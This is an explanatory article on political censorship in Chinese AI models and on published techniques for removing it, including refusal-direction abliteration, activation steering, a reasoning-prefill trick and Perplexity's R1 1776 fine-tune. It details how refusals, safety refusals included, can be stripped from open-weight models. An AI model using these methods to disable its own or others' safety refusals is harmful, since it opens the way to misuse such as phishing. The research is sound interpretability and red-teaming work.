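# Using published interpretability and fine-tuning research to remove state censorship from AI models

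## How political censorship is built into AI models

Some large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decline to discuss subjects that a government restricts, or answer with that government's own version of events. The best-documented cases come from China, where the law requires companies to keep certain political content out of their AI services. Chinese companies also release many of their models for anyone to download, so people elsewhere can study how the censorship works and try to remove it. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove its censorship.

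Many of the methods used to censor AI models come from alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as their developers intend. Critics say that publishing this research helps censors, because a method that reliably makes a model decline to explain how to build a bomb can also make it decline to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The counterargument is that publishing the research also lets people remove the censorship, at least when they have a copy of the model.

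In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 further questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed. The researchers also got R1 to answer 97.86% of the questions it normally censors by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if once was not enough.

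### What a download contains

A model stores what it has learned in its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its trained weights. With a hosted service, the company keeps the model on its own machines, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API).

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, using a very large body of text. In post-training, they shape how the model answers, including what it declines to answer. They do this partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also have people compare the model's answers, then train it towards the ones those people prefer.

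Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the second stage, post-training, rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of a neutral core. If so, there is no separate censorship component to delete. Removing the censorship requires changing the weights or intervening in the computation as the model runs, and either may affect the model's other behavior.

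Nearly all commercial models refuse some requests. A model makes a safety refusal when it declines to help with something dangerous or criminal, and a political refusal when it declines because the subject is politically restricted. People often confuse the two. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. The researchers therefore counted a refusal as political ("local" censorship, in their terms) only when models from other companies would answer the prompt.

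### Three places to censor

Censorship can first enter a model through its training data. If censors have already removed an event from the Chinese internet, a model that learns from that text will know little about it, and if state media fill the gap, the model will pick up their account. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that tested this effect directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with almost no Chinese state media in its training data, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The new version gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. Because the state-scripted text was concentrated and added late in training, the experiment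 is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in ordinary models.

Data of this kind also reaches American models. In the same study, Claude Opus's answers were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English in 88.2% of comparisons, and GPT-3.5's were in 72.6%. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also reports signs of censorship bias in every model it covers, using a classifier that distinguished sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy.

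The second place censorship can enter a model is post-training, where the developer has the most direct control. The Taiwan experiment shows how few examples this can take. Political refusals can also arise at this stage without a government ordering them. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for material criticising political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Some refusals cited the foreign country's laws as the reason.

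The third place is outside the model, in separate software that a company can run around a hosted service to inspect questions and answers and block some of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a "risk control system" for DeepSeek's own service. In safety tests with prompts designed to get past a model's defences, R1 rejected 1.9% of requests on its own and 87.3% with the risk control system switched on. Those tests concerned dangerous content in general, but they give an idea of how much of a service's refusing can happen outside the weights. DeepSeek notes that people who run the model themselves do not get this layer.

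A downloaded model retains the first two kinds of censorship, which are in its weights, but not the third, which runs on the company's servers. When Naseh and colleagues ran the downloadable version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, it clearly refused only 13 of about 10,030 sensitive questions, but they found the same model much stricter on its official website. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found in manual tests that hosted services could censor whole conversations and accounts, not just single answers. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, certain questions triggered a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

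### What Chinese law requires, and of whom

The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, and the same list includes terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The article also calls for providers to make generated content more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out well-documented events.

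Several other articles are relevant to where companies put the censorship. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model ("model optimization training"), and report it. Article 17 requires services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. They also quote an official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign in which two companies improved the software they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic material.

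Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China, and under Article 22, offering a model through an API counts as a service. The rules don't cover companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The news site anoni.net (2026), in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, found no provision specifically on publishing weights. Pan and Xu say the Interim Measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release, which seems broader than the text supports.

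The wording alone would allow a Chinese company to censor its domestic service with filters outside the model and publish an uncensored model for everyone else. DeepSeek did not do that with R1. The simplest guess is that a company would rather train one model than two, and that this model has to be fit for the Chinese market.

### Refusals, missing reasoning and the official line

Refusal is the easiest form of political censorship to spot. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and described itself as a helpful and harmless assistant. Models can also refuse questions that aren't about politics. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

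Thought suppression occurs only in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. R1 puts this reasoning between two markers. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it printed the markers with nothing between them, then stated that Taiwan has always belonged to China.

That statement is also an example of the third form, the state-aligned answer, in which the model repeats the government's account or leaves out what the government suppresses, instead of refusing to answer. An omission can be harder to notice, because a reader who doesn't already know the missing fact may have no reason to suspect a gap. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship in China, it answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system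 that blocks foreign websites.

Other wrong answers are harder to classify. A Chinese model told the same researchers that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This could be censorship, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that a model will also invent things when it has little training data on a subject. Retraining that only stops a model from refusing would not supply the missing facts.

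### How much censorship researchers have found

Naseh and colleagues built a set of about 10,030 questions that R1 censors. They drew 96 sensitive categories from an archive of deleted articles kept by China Digital Times, an independent outlet that tracks Chinese censorship, and gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored. R1's censorship rate on this set in English is therefore 100% by construction and does not measure how often R1 censors in general.

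In a second, more informative test, the researchers generated 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories without first checking how R1 would respond. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 of the categories. The lowest censorship rate was 66.67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign of the late 1950s, which ended in famine.

In 97.3% of the cases in the main set, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused to answer in only 2.7%, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the cases. The trigger also seems narrow, since R1 showed no censorship when summarising or translating articles on the same subjects, including 1,965 that censors had removed from the Chinese internet.

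They also tested DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, on the main question set, and it censored its answers to 13.4% of the questions. *DeepSeek-R1* states that both models start from the same pretrained base, so their pretraining data cannot explain the difference, and post-training is the most likely cause. The questions were chosen because R1 had failed on them, which somewhat biases the comparison against R1. Six smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples of R1's output censored 0.3% or less. Presumably very few of those samples concerned Chinese politics.

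For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025 to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive and 20 harmless topics for comparison. Only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%) met a hard refusal. Four of these returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned a blank response. For another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's reasoning used keywords from the question but its final answer contained none of them. Neither result occurred with the harmless topics. Questions about legal institutions, political ideology and history were censored most, while those about technology or the environment showed no censorship by either measure.

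These results do not fit well with those in *R1dacted*. When Naseh and colleagues translated their questions into Chinese, R1 censored 99.57% of them, almost always with no reasoning at all, whereas in the API audit its reasoning mentioned every topic that got past the hard refusals. Question selection is a likely cause. *R1dacted* kept only questions that R1 censored, while the audit used every topic in an archive that includes plenty of economic and cultural stories. An open invitation to comment on a "social issue" may also be less likely to trigger censorship than a pointed question from Reddit. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier team had tested the smaller fine-tuned models, which might be stricter, but this is a misreading, since those models hardly censored anything.

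Qiu and colleagues then fed R1's reasoning into DeepSeek-V3 and treated the output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers lacked words such as "government", "transparency" and "objective" more often than V3's did. This part of the audit is weaker because V3 is itself somewhat censored, and because other missing words on the list, such as "suggestion" and "improve", are ones a model might well write when given a draft with no instructions.

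Pan and Xu made the broadest comparison, covering four Chinese models and five American ones. Their 145 questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The results below are for questions in Chinese and are calculated from the regression in Pan and Xu's supporting information.

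| Model | Origin | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32.0% | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | China | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4 | US | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0.0% | 6.2% |

The gap in refusals is clear, but the gap in accuracy is less uniform, since only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5. BaiChuan's figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the number of observations in the regression suggests that the total includes refused questions. If so, BaiChuan's errors all came from the roughly 40% of questions it answered, and about one in five of those answers was completely wrong. By the same calculation, more than a third of DeepSeek's answers were wrong.

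Pan and Xu tested two explanations other than government pressure. The first was that the Chinese models have a general technical weakness. On 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that Chinese media discuss openly, these models behaved much more like the American ones, which counts against that explanation. The second was that censored Chinese training text had shaped the models. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if this were true, but the difference within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Training data alone therefore looks insufficient as an explanation. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. They also queried the models through APIs, so they cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of a filter.

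Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite language gap. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models, and DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Ko takes this as a sign of deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions are too few to support that conclusion. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, while Pan and Xu used the mainland's simplified characters, and this difference might by itself lead a model to give more Taiwanese answers. The two studies also measured different things. To pass Ko's test, a model had to avoid Beijing's stock phrases and acknowledge Taiwan's self-government, so a fluent state-aligned answer failed, whereas a count of refusals would not include it.

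The most recent figure is from October 2026, when the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions, in Chinese, to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. According to anoni.net, a second language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (86.7%) to be censored. Interpretic publishes a decensored version of Qwen3.8-27B, so it has an interest in a high number, and it has not said which model did the judging. The judge counted censored answers of any kind, so the 86.7% is not comparable with DeepSeek's 36.5% and does not show that Chinese models have become stricter since 2025.

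## The case that openness helps evaders, and how refusals are removed

Governments and AI companies can study how models refuse requests even if nobody publishes on the subject, but ordinary users mostly can't. Supporters of open publication therefore argue that secrecy would hurt users more than it would hurt censors. Cyberey and Evans (2025) make this argument in the ethics statement of *Steering the CensorShip*, a paper on removing censorship from open-weight models. They write that it is important "that this knowledge is in the open literature", because companies and governments that kept it to themselves might use it in ways that harm society.

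Cyberey and Evans describe a hypothetical dissident in an oppressive country who could use an altered model to read about censored subjects or to help with "counter-regime communication", without needing the resources to train an uncensored model from scratch. They also describe a hypothetical criminal who wants a model to write phishing messages. The method works equally well for both, as they acknowledge. They believe that a better understanding of censorship is "on net a benefit", but they don't estimate the size of the benefit or the harm.

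They also argue that safety training and censorship have the same objective, to stop a model from producing output its trainer doesn't want. Which word people use depends on their values. This is reasonable as a description of the technique, but it raises an objection. If political and safety refusals work the same way inside a model, removing the political refusals may also remove the safety refusals.

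Other researchers have given more modest reasons for publishing. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) chose Chinese political censorship partly because it let them study refusal without the severe risks of working on violence or crime. They add that their work gives wrongdoers nothing fundamentally new, because methods for disabling safety training are already public, as are models without it. Leonard Lin (2024) looked for public work on censorship in Chinese models, found very little, and published *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* to help others trying to describe how these models behave.

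### The refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each layer turns every fragment of text into a list of numbers called an activation. In Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The points for requests the model refuses tend to lie to one side of the points for requests it answers, and the refusal direction is the direction from the answered points to the refused ones.

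To find it, researchers average the activations of the refused requests, average those of the answered requests, and subtract the second average from the first. They then scale the result to length one and call it r. To remove this direction from an activation h, they compute

h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, the refusal direction. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of h that lies along r, and the subtraction removes that part.

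Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·r = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the part of h along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it gives h' = (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with r is 0, so it carries no signal along r. Another request, with h = (−1, 2), becomes (−1.6, 1.2), which also has a dot product of 0 with r. The model can still tell the two requests apart, but not by their position along the refusal direction. The operation removes one dimension, which is half of this two-dimensional space but very little of a space with 4,096 dimensions. This helps explain why an altered model can still write fluently.

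Activation steering changes a model's activations as it runs by adding or removing a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. By comparing each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, they found a single direction that controlled refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer with the direction removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

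Arditi and colleagues also showed that a single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction every time the model runs. The edit changes the weights that determine what each layer writes into the activations, subtracting whatever they would write along r, so the direction never appears. People now call this abliteration, a term coined by a developer known as FailSpy. The result is an ordinary model file that its maker can share online. Unlike fine-tuning, the edit involves no further training and no examples of desired answers.

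The edit did little damage to the models' general abilities. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

How well the edit worked depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of a conversation. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the edited versions of three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 4.4% with Meta's default system prompt, which instructs it to avoid harmful content, and 62.9% without a system prompt. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit disables a model's trained refusals but does not stop it from following instructions. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the system prompt.

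The paper was a safety warning. The researchers concluded that open chat models were "defenseless" against a simple edit, and they hoped their work would inform the debate about releasing such models. Six of the 13 models were Chinese, but the experiments used harmful requests and did not test political censorship.

### The first political use

Leonard Lin seems to have been the first to use the method against political refusals. His write-up was online by 9 June 2024, when Willison (2024) linked to it on his blog. The preprint by Arditi and colleagues is dated 17 June, so Lin worked from an earlier account they had posted online.

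Lin started the project, called deccp, while considering Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as a starting point for fine-tuning. He wanted to know whether its censorship would be a problem, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest sensitive questions, tried them on the model, and kept about 95 that it reliably refused. After abliteration, the model refused only about 20% of them. Its overall score on a mixed set of benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.4345 to 0.4285.

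The abliterated model's answers were often no better. When asked in English about the Uyghur internment camps in Xinjiang, the original model had refused to answer, while the abliterated one called the camps "a complete lie made up by those with ulterior motives". This closely matched the original model's answer in Chinese. Lin concluded that abliteration could remove most of the refusals without necessarily improving the state-aligned answers. He advised people bothered by those answers to avoid Alibaba's post-trained version and use a model that someone else had fine-tuned from the pretrained base.

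Lin also found that the original model refused over 80% fewer of these questions in Chinese than in English. He had chosen the questions because the model refused them in English, which would exaggerate any difference in that direction, so his result may not contradict Pan and Xu's, which seems to point the other way. Some of the Chinese answers were entirely made up. When Lin asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022, the model told a story about a woman who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s.

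The way Lin did the work supports the case for openness at least as much as his results do. It took him a weekend. On the project's page, *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, he describes his understanding of linear algebra as "patchy at best" and the code as mostly copied "from smarter people". He credits Arditi and colleagues for the technique and links to other people's explanations and code. Because the method and code were published and the weights were downloadable, one person with modest expertise could remove most of the political refusals from a large company's model. However, Lin was not living under the censorship, and he wrote that after publishing he probably shouldn't plan to visit China soon.

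### Restoring suppressed reasoning

Cyberey and Evans made the method more precise by sorting requests according to how the model responded, rather than by whether they were harmful, as Arditi and colleagues had done. They sampled the opening words of the model's replies, scored each request from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal, and gave the clearest cases more weight in the averages. They used requests with scores near zero to set a neutral midpoint. Moving an activation to that midpoint made the models refuse about half the time, so the researchers had to push it further towards compliance to get answers.

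They first tried steering on eight open-weight models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and 01.AI. Without steering, the average probability of refusal on 100 requests for help with misuse was between 66% and 97%, depending on the model. Steering reduced it to between 2% and 16%. These were safety refusals, so the result is stronger evidence that the method would help criminals than that it would help dissidents get around censorship.

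The political part of the study concerned thought suppression, in which a model skips its reasoning. Cyberey and Evans tested three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models fine-tuned on its output. They used 1,455 politically sensitive prompts from two public collections, one of them Lin's, and compared them with 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

| Distilled R1 model | Skipped reasoning, sensitive | Refused, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Refused, harmful |
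|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.79% | 24.95% | 1.95% | 6.63% |
| 7 billion parameters | 75.26% | 32.44% | 5.07% | 23.00% |
| 32 billion parameters | 74.78% | 43.57% | 2.92% | 25.73% |

All three models skipped their reasoning on at most 3% of the harmless prompts, so the behaviour was closely tied to politics. When a model refused a sensitive prompt, it had nearly always skipped its reasoning. On another 33% to 44% of the sensitive prompts, depending on the model, it skipped its reasoning but still answered, often with something close to the Chinese government's position. Refusals tended to concern historical events and criticism of leaders, while answers without reasoning more often concerned China's sovereignty.

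These rates are far higher than those of Naseh and colleagues, who found almost no censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models. The difference may come from how each team started the model's output. Cyberey and Evans supplied only the marker that opens the reasoning, so the model could close it immediately. DeepSeek recommends starting the output in a way that forces the model to reason, and a team that did so would see much less thought suppression. The two teams also used different questions. Censorship in these models seems to depend heavily on how the reply begins, as it does in R1 itself.

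Thought suppression is easier to measure than refusal because the model's next step after the opening marker shows whether it will reason. Cyberey and Evans used the probability of each outcome as their score and computed a direction for thought suppression in the 7-billion-parameter model. Steering against this direction made the model more likely to reason, and steering along it had the opposite effect.

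Their evidence about the resulting answers consists of examples. When steered against thought suppression, the model explained why the Tiananmen Square killings are a taboo subject in China and mentioned political suppression and censorship. On Taiwan, it at first repeated that there is only one China. With mild steering it acknowledged that the question was complicated, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. The Tiananmen answer looks like the model revealing knowledge it already had. The Taiwan answer is harder to interpret, because Taiwan's status is disputed and stronger steering might have moved the model from one side's position to the other's.

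### Keeping the safety refusals

The best answer so far to the objection about safety comes from García-Ferrero and colleagues at Multiverse Computing. They wanted a direction that would remove political refusals but leave safety refusals intact. To find it, they used the same two public collections of sensitive prompts as Cyberey and Evans, along with ordinary questions about China. In an extended version, they added mathematics, programming and general conversation to make the answered requests more varied.

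They also changed how they counted refusals. A second language model classified several answers to each prompt, and it could count state-aligned answers, changes of subject and omissions as refusals, so their figures for political refusals include more than explicit refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), by contrast, counts only explicit refusals, not selective framing or omission.

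Their most successful direction was a weighted, ridge-regularized one. The weighting follows Cyberey and Evans: clear refusals and clear answers count for more, and ambiguous cases provide the midpoint. The ridge part deals with a weakness of simple averages. Suppose refused and answered requests differ on average by 3 in one coordinate and by 1 in another. If the answered requests already vary widely in the first coordinate, perhaps because they cover many subjects, that coordinate may be of little use for telling the two groups apart, despite the larger difference.

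To correct for this, the method divides each difference by how much the answered requests vary. If the variance is 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the two vary independently, the differences become 3/9 and 1/1, and the second coordinate now counts for more. The division becomes unstable when a variance is close to zero, so the method adds a small constant to each one. With a constant of 1, the results are 3/10 = 0.3 and 1/2 = 0.5. In a real model the coordinates do not vary independently, so the calculation uses the full matrix of their variances and covariances:

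v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference between the averages, Σ is the matrix for the answered requests, λ is the constant, and I is the identity matrix, so λI adds λ to each variance. Scaling v to length one gives the steering direction. The researchers then applied small pushes at several layers and searched for a combination that removed enough refusals while changing the model's ordinary answers as little as possible.

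| Qwen model | Political refusals | Safety refusals | Engineering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% | 76.88 → 67.70 |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% | 66.77 → 66.15 |
| 4 billion parameters, non-reasoning | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% | 61.61 → 61.20 |

In the 80-billion-parameter model, the method cut political refusals by about three-quarters, to 23.82% of 340 prompts. The model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests from a standard test. García-Ferrero and colleagues regard the 23.82% rate as full removal. They say some of the political prompts could reasonably count as harmful, because they involve incitement to insurrection or "activities that carry severe legal consequences". They had therefore set a target refusal rate of 30% to 40%.

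This reasoning is only partly convincing. At a refusal rate of 23.82%, the model still refused about 81 prompts, but the rate does not show whether those were the dangerous ones. If the researchers were right that at least 102 prompts deserved a refusal, the model must have answered some of them. The legal standard is also awkward in a study of censorship, since ordinary political criticism can carry severe legal consequences in China.

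The successful result was one of eight on the 80-billion-parameter model, where the researchers combined four ways of computing the direction with two sets of training prompts. In the other seven, safety refusals fell to between 81% and 92%. Even the weighted ridge method lowered safety refusals by nine points when they used only the narrower set of prompts about China, and it left political refusals at 47.35%. Varied examples of ordinary requests therefore seem to matter as much as the formula. The researchers also mention adding harmful requests from earlier studies, but the other prompts already account for the totals they report, so it is unclear how much these requests helped protect the safety refusals.

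Of the eight versions, the one that was best for refusals was also the worst on engineering questions, where it lost more than nine points. Its philosophy score fell by 3.4 points, while its health and arithmetic scores hardly changed. García-Ferrero and colleagues do not explain the engineering loss, but it may have occurred because this version altered more layers than any other. They tested only three subjects from a much larger exam, so there could be similar losses in the other subjects.

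The objection is much stronger for the 4-billion-parameter models. The non-reasoning version went from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing 55%, even though the researchers used their best method and the larger set of prompts. They believe that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, while a large model has room to represent different kinds separately. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two small models have the same number of parameters and the reasoning version kept far more of its safety refusals. The 80-billion-parameter model also has a different architecture, and three models are too few to separate these factors. The pattern is inconvenient for evaders because decensoring did the most damage to safety in the models that are cheapest to run at home.

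### Whether political and safety refusals are separate

If political and safety refusals used separate directions, removing one kind without the other should be fairly easy. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared the two directions in five models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Frank measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. In four of the models, including Qwen3-8B and a distilled R1, the cosine was close to 0 at nearly every layer examined.

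The exception was GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The cosine in its early layers was 0.93 when Frank used a narrow set of political prompts, but 0.16 with a broader set. These estimates are also sensitive to sample size. For 01.AI's Yi model, an early test with eight pairs of safety prompts gave a cosine of 0.83, while a test with 120 pairs gave 0.06.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of separate refusal mechanisms than they might seem. Frank's political direction is the difference between prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and matching prompts on other subjects, whether or not the model refused them. It may therefore capture the subject of a question more than the decision to refuse it. Yi, for example, has a political direction of this kind but never refused a political prompt in English. A model could represent two kinds of request quite differently and still refuse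 both through the same later steps.

Frank's results for Qwen3-8B suggest some sharing of this sort. Removing the safety direction also weakened the model's political censorship, although the two directions were almost perpendicular. Of 48 answers given with the safety direction removed, 35% were still political refusals and 23% were evasions, so Frank's claim that this removed the censorship is too strong. Those figures combine weak and strong interventions, and the strongest may have worked better. Removing the political direction ended the refusals completely, but the model then often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

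*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 kinds of refusal in three older models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refused prompts included requests for help with crime, requests for professional advice, and questions too incomplete to answer. Each kind of refusal had its own direction, and the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. But adding any of the directions made the model more likely to refuse requests of every kind. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals.

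Removal was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or based on treating them as human. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals of every kind. The researchers then broke the activations down into simpler features and found that many kinds of refusal shared a core set, while other features were specific to particular kinds. The 11 kinds did not include state censorship, but if political refusals follow the same pattern, the outcome will depend a lot on the examples used to compute the direction, as García-Ferrero and colleagues also found.

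In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced refusals through attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Frank studied political refusals in Qwen3-8B and safety refusals in models from Microsoft and Google. In each of the three models, one head in a middle layer seemed to trigger the refusal and several later heads strengthened it. This shows that political and safety refusals can be organised similarly, but because no model was tested for both, it remains unclear whether they use the same heads within one model.

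The refusals also did not depend on a single attention head. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests when the trigger head was disabled, but only 8 when ten heads across several layers were disabled.

Even political refusals may not share one direction. In Qwen3-8B, a direction that Frank computed from Tiananmen prompts alone stopped nearly all refusals about Tiananmen, but one computed from eight political subjects together reduced refusals on a broad set of prompts from 23.6% to only about 18%. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, another company's model, refusals went from 5 to 4 out of 48, which could easily be chance. Someone who wants to decensor a new model has to compute a direction for that model, so a published method is more useful to them than a published direction.

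## Retraining a censored model, from R1 1776 onwards

Leonard Lin's abliterated Qwen2 stopped refusing but still repeated the official line on Xinjiang. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers can, in principle, change what a model says as well as whether it answers. It takes more work than abliteration, because someone has to collect the questions, produce the answers and pay for the training. The best-known attempts have come from companies that wanted to use or sell a Chinese model outside China.

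### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity wanted to use DeepSeek-R1 in its search service, but the model's censorship was an obstacle. Perplexity's announcement, reproduced in Ollama's *r1-1776*, gives an example. When a user asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and declined to comment on the stock market. An investor with no interest in Chinese politics could reasonably ask this question, so the censorship made the model less useful to ordinary customers.

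Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, then used the list to build a classifier that could recognise questions on those topics in several languages. It ran the classifier over real users' questions and kept 40,000 that were flagged with high confidence, contained no personal information, and came from users who had explicitly agreed to let the company train on their questions. Real questions are a better guide to what people want to know than invented ones, but the classifier could only find questions on topics the experts had already thought of.

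The answers were harder to get because each training example needed a valid chain of reasoning as well as a factual answer. Examples without that reasoning might have reinforced R1's habit of skipping it. Perplexity wrote only that it used "various approaches" to collect the answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the answers and the reasoning came from. On the model's download page, a user called Jefeng asked for the examples in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?* Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether another AI model wrote the answers, or check the answers on disputed subjects.

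Perplexity then fine-tuned the full 671-billion-parameter R1 using an adapted version of NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training large models. It announced the result on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*, and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. There is also a version with 70 billion parameters.

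To test R1 1776, Perplexity compiled more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive questions, DeepSeek-V3 about 73%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5% and o3-mini about 1%, while GPT-4o and R1 1776 censored none.

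These percentages depend heavily on the test. V3 censored far less than R1 on Naseh and colleagues' questions, but the two models censored at almost the same rate on Perplexity's. It is also unclear whether Perplexity's test included topics outside the 300 used in training. If it didn't, the perfect score mostly shows that the model had learned its training examples, and is weaker evidence about topics the experts missed.

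Perplexity's *R1 1776* states that the retrained model performed "on par" with the original in mathematics and reasoning. DeepLearning.AI's account supports this for four public tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. On three, the models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point. On the fourth, a set of 30 competition problems from 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem. All four tests are in English. Microsoft later tested R1 1776 on school mathematics problems in Chinese and found what it called a significant regression, so the retraining did weaken the model's mathematics in Chinese, which Perplexity's public tests did not cover.

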